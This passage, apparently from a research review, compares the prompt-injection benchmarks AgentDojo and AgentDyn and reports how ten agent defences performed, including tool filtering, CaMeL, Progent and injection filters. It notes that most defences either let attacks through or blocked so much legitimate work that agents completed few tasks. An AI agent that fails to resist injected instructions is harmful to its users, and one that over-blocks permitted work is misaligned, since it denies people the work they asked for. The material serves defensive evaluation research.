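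| Average per user task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Available tools | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| Applications involved | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Li and colleagues tested ten defences and concluded that almost all of them either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Agents using tool filtering or CaMeL completed many fewer tasks because these defences depend on the initial plan. Progent did much worse than it had on AgentDojo because accurate policies are harder to write for a larger set of tools. Some filters that look for injected instructions couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones, and the agents using them completed almost no tasks.

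AgentDyn's tasks are harder than AgentDojo's, but it uses the same standard attack by default. Its results are therefore better evidence of how much defences reduce task completion than of how well they stop attacks. They also suggest that CaMeL's loss of only seven points on AgentDojo depended heavily on the kind of task. Li and colleagues don't describe FIDES, so their results don't show how it would perform on these tasks.
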